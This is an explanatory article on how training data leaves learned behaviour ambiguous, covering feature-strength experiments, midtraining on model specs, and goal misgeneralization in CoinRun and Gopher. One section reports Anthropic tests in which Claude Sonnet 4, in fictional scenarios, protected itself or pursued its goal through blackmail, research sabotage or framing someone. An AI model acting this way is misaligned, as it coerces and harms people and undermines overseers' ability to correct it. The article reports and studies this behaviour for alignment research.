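Differences in strength add up, much as they do with chess ratings. If language beats code by 3.4 and code beats lying by 5, language should beat lying by about 8.4. No set of strengths fits every pair exactly, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total squared error. They could build test passages for 663 pairs of features. When they left out one pair at a time and calculated the strengths from the rest, the strengths predicted the winner of the missing pair 92.4 percent of the time.

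Language and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect almost every word of a passage. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies would therefore probably learn some other property if that property always accompanied the lies in its training set.

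When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40 percent of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same answer. Which feature a model relied on could also depend on how the features were paired. A model that learned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones relied on mood. When the researchers made the confident passages sad and the hedged ones happy, the model relied on confidence instead.

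AI agents did much of the work on these experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80 percent chance of being right.

### Why probes and fine-tuned models disagree

The researchers also trained probes on the same passages. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input and leaves the model unchanged. Here, each probe's input was the average of those values over all the words in a passage.

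A short calculation shows which feature such a probe will follow. Let m be the average over all four kinds of passage. Suppose Spanish adds a vector u (a list of numbers) to m and English subtracts it, while code adds v and prose subtracts it. Spanish code is then at m + u + v and English prose at m − u − v. The probe separates them along the direction u + v. Spanish prose is at m + u − v, so its score, measured from m, is

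(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|².

If this difference is positive, the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the average further, and a feature's strength is proportional to the square of how far it moves the average. Changing the pairing to Spanish prose and English code gives the same difference, which fits the finding that the pairing mattered almost only in fine-tuning. The real probes roughly matched the formula, and the strengths correctly predicted the winner of a missing pair 96.5 percent of the time.

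In fine-tuned models, a feature's effect on the average predicted its strength less well. Some features, especially fixed marks such as a random string inserted once, were much stronger than this effect would suggest. A single string barely changes an average over a whole passage, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model can learn to detect the string and carry that information to the position where it answers. The researchers suggest roughly this explanation but could not confirm it. It is supported by their finding that a feature's effect on the internal values at the last position before the answer better predicted its strength in fine-tuning.

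### Naming the intended feature

A designer can tell a pretrained language model which feature is intended by naming it in the prompt, which isn't possible with a small Boolean network whose intended rule is majority. The language model already connects the word "code" with the property it describes. In the feature-strength experiments, a prompt might ask the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else.

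With fine-tuning, naming a feature in the instruction usually moved the model towards that feature, including in most cases where the model had relied more on the other one. Some weak features, such as lying, were hard to strengthen in the small model, but naming them worked well in a model with 27 billion parameters. Naming a feature had little effect on the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the values the model computed for it. The instruction evidently changed the model's answer but had little effect on its representation of the passage.

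Like the assumption of symmetry in the three-bit example, the instruction rules out a function that fits the labels. It can do this only if the model has already learned the feature and a name for it in pretraining.

A designer can also add labelled examples of one of the missing combinations. Suppose code is the intended feature, and the training set now includes Spanish prose with the answer Y. Language alone no longer fits, but "code" and "code written in Spanish" both do, and they differ only on English code. Putting 011 back into the three-bit training set similarly left two possible functions, majority and one other. Here, though, the intended rule is simpler because it depends on one feature instead of two.

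Across the 663 pairs, adding a third combination was enough for the model to classify the fourth correctly in 69 percent of cases. The model generally failed when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 on the log-odds scale, and most failures involved behaviours such as lying.

### Demonstrations of good behaviour

Companies that build AI assistants often fine-tune them on conversations in which an assistant behaves well. These examples can also be ambiguous. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with preferences about cheese. In one example, the assistant in the training conversations favoured cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a preference for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses.

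Before this fine-tuning, Li and Wichers's team trained two copies of a pretrained model on different sets of documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American values. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, so the conversations could not have caused the difference in how the copies later behaved. The first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

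Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied a more serious case. It put a model in a fictional situation where it could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
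|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of conduct. The model trained on ethical advice did better in that audit, although in its training examples the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma.

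Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also improved the model's behavior on the tests. In another experiment, training on such documents and on stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

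Kutasov and colleagues measured what the models did, not which rules they had learned. It is therefore an interpretation to say that the first kind of training taught a narrow rule, such as "behave well in situations that look like this", and that the other kinds taught the intended one. A model that had learned the narrow rule should also have done very well on the tests, but training on good behaviour without the added reasoning only brought the rate down to 15 percent. A narrow rule fits the third and fourth rows of the table better, where the models did well on the tests but not in the audit.

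The training sets also differed in their answers, not only in the situations they described. Claude had rewritten the answers in the advice set to match the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. Changing the situation was therefore not enough, and the content of the answers mattered a great deal.

Kutasov and colleagues explain the original misbehaviour differently. They argue that most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

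Training on documents doesn't always generalize as well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in closely related tests, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. OpenAI calls these early results. They don't directly contradict the other company's results, because the two companies used different models, documents and tests. Together, the results show that the method's success depends on details nobody has yet identified.

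### An unintended goal

A similar ambiguity can arise when a system learns from rewards instead of labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. When the end wall was made passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

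The reward was correct in every training level, just as all six labels were correct in the three-bit example. But pursuing an unintended goal differs from giving a wrong output. A network that copies the first bit gives one wrong output for the input 011, with no further consequences. The game agent took a long series of suitable actions, adjusting them to obstacles in levels it had never seen, and ended up in the wrong place.

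*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for cases in which a system can still do the intended task but behaves as if it were pursuing something else. The definition doesn't require the system to have a desire or an internal representation of a goal. In one example, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent followed the guide competently and kept losing points, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

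Shah and colleagues found a milder case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which it had to request the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. Requesting only unknown values and always asking a question before answering would have led to the same behaviour in those dialogues. Given 6 + 2, the model responded, "What's 6?" When the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer, 8, so a test that checked only the final answer would have missed the unnecessary question.
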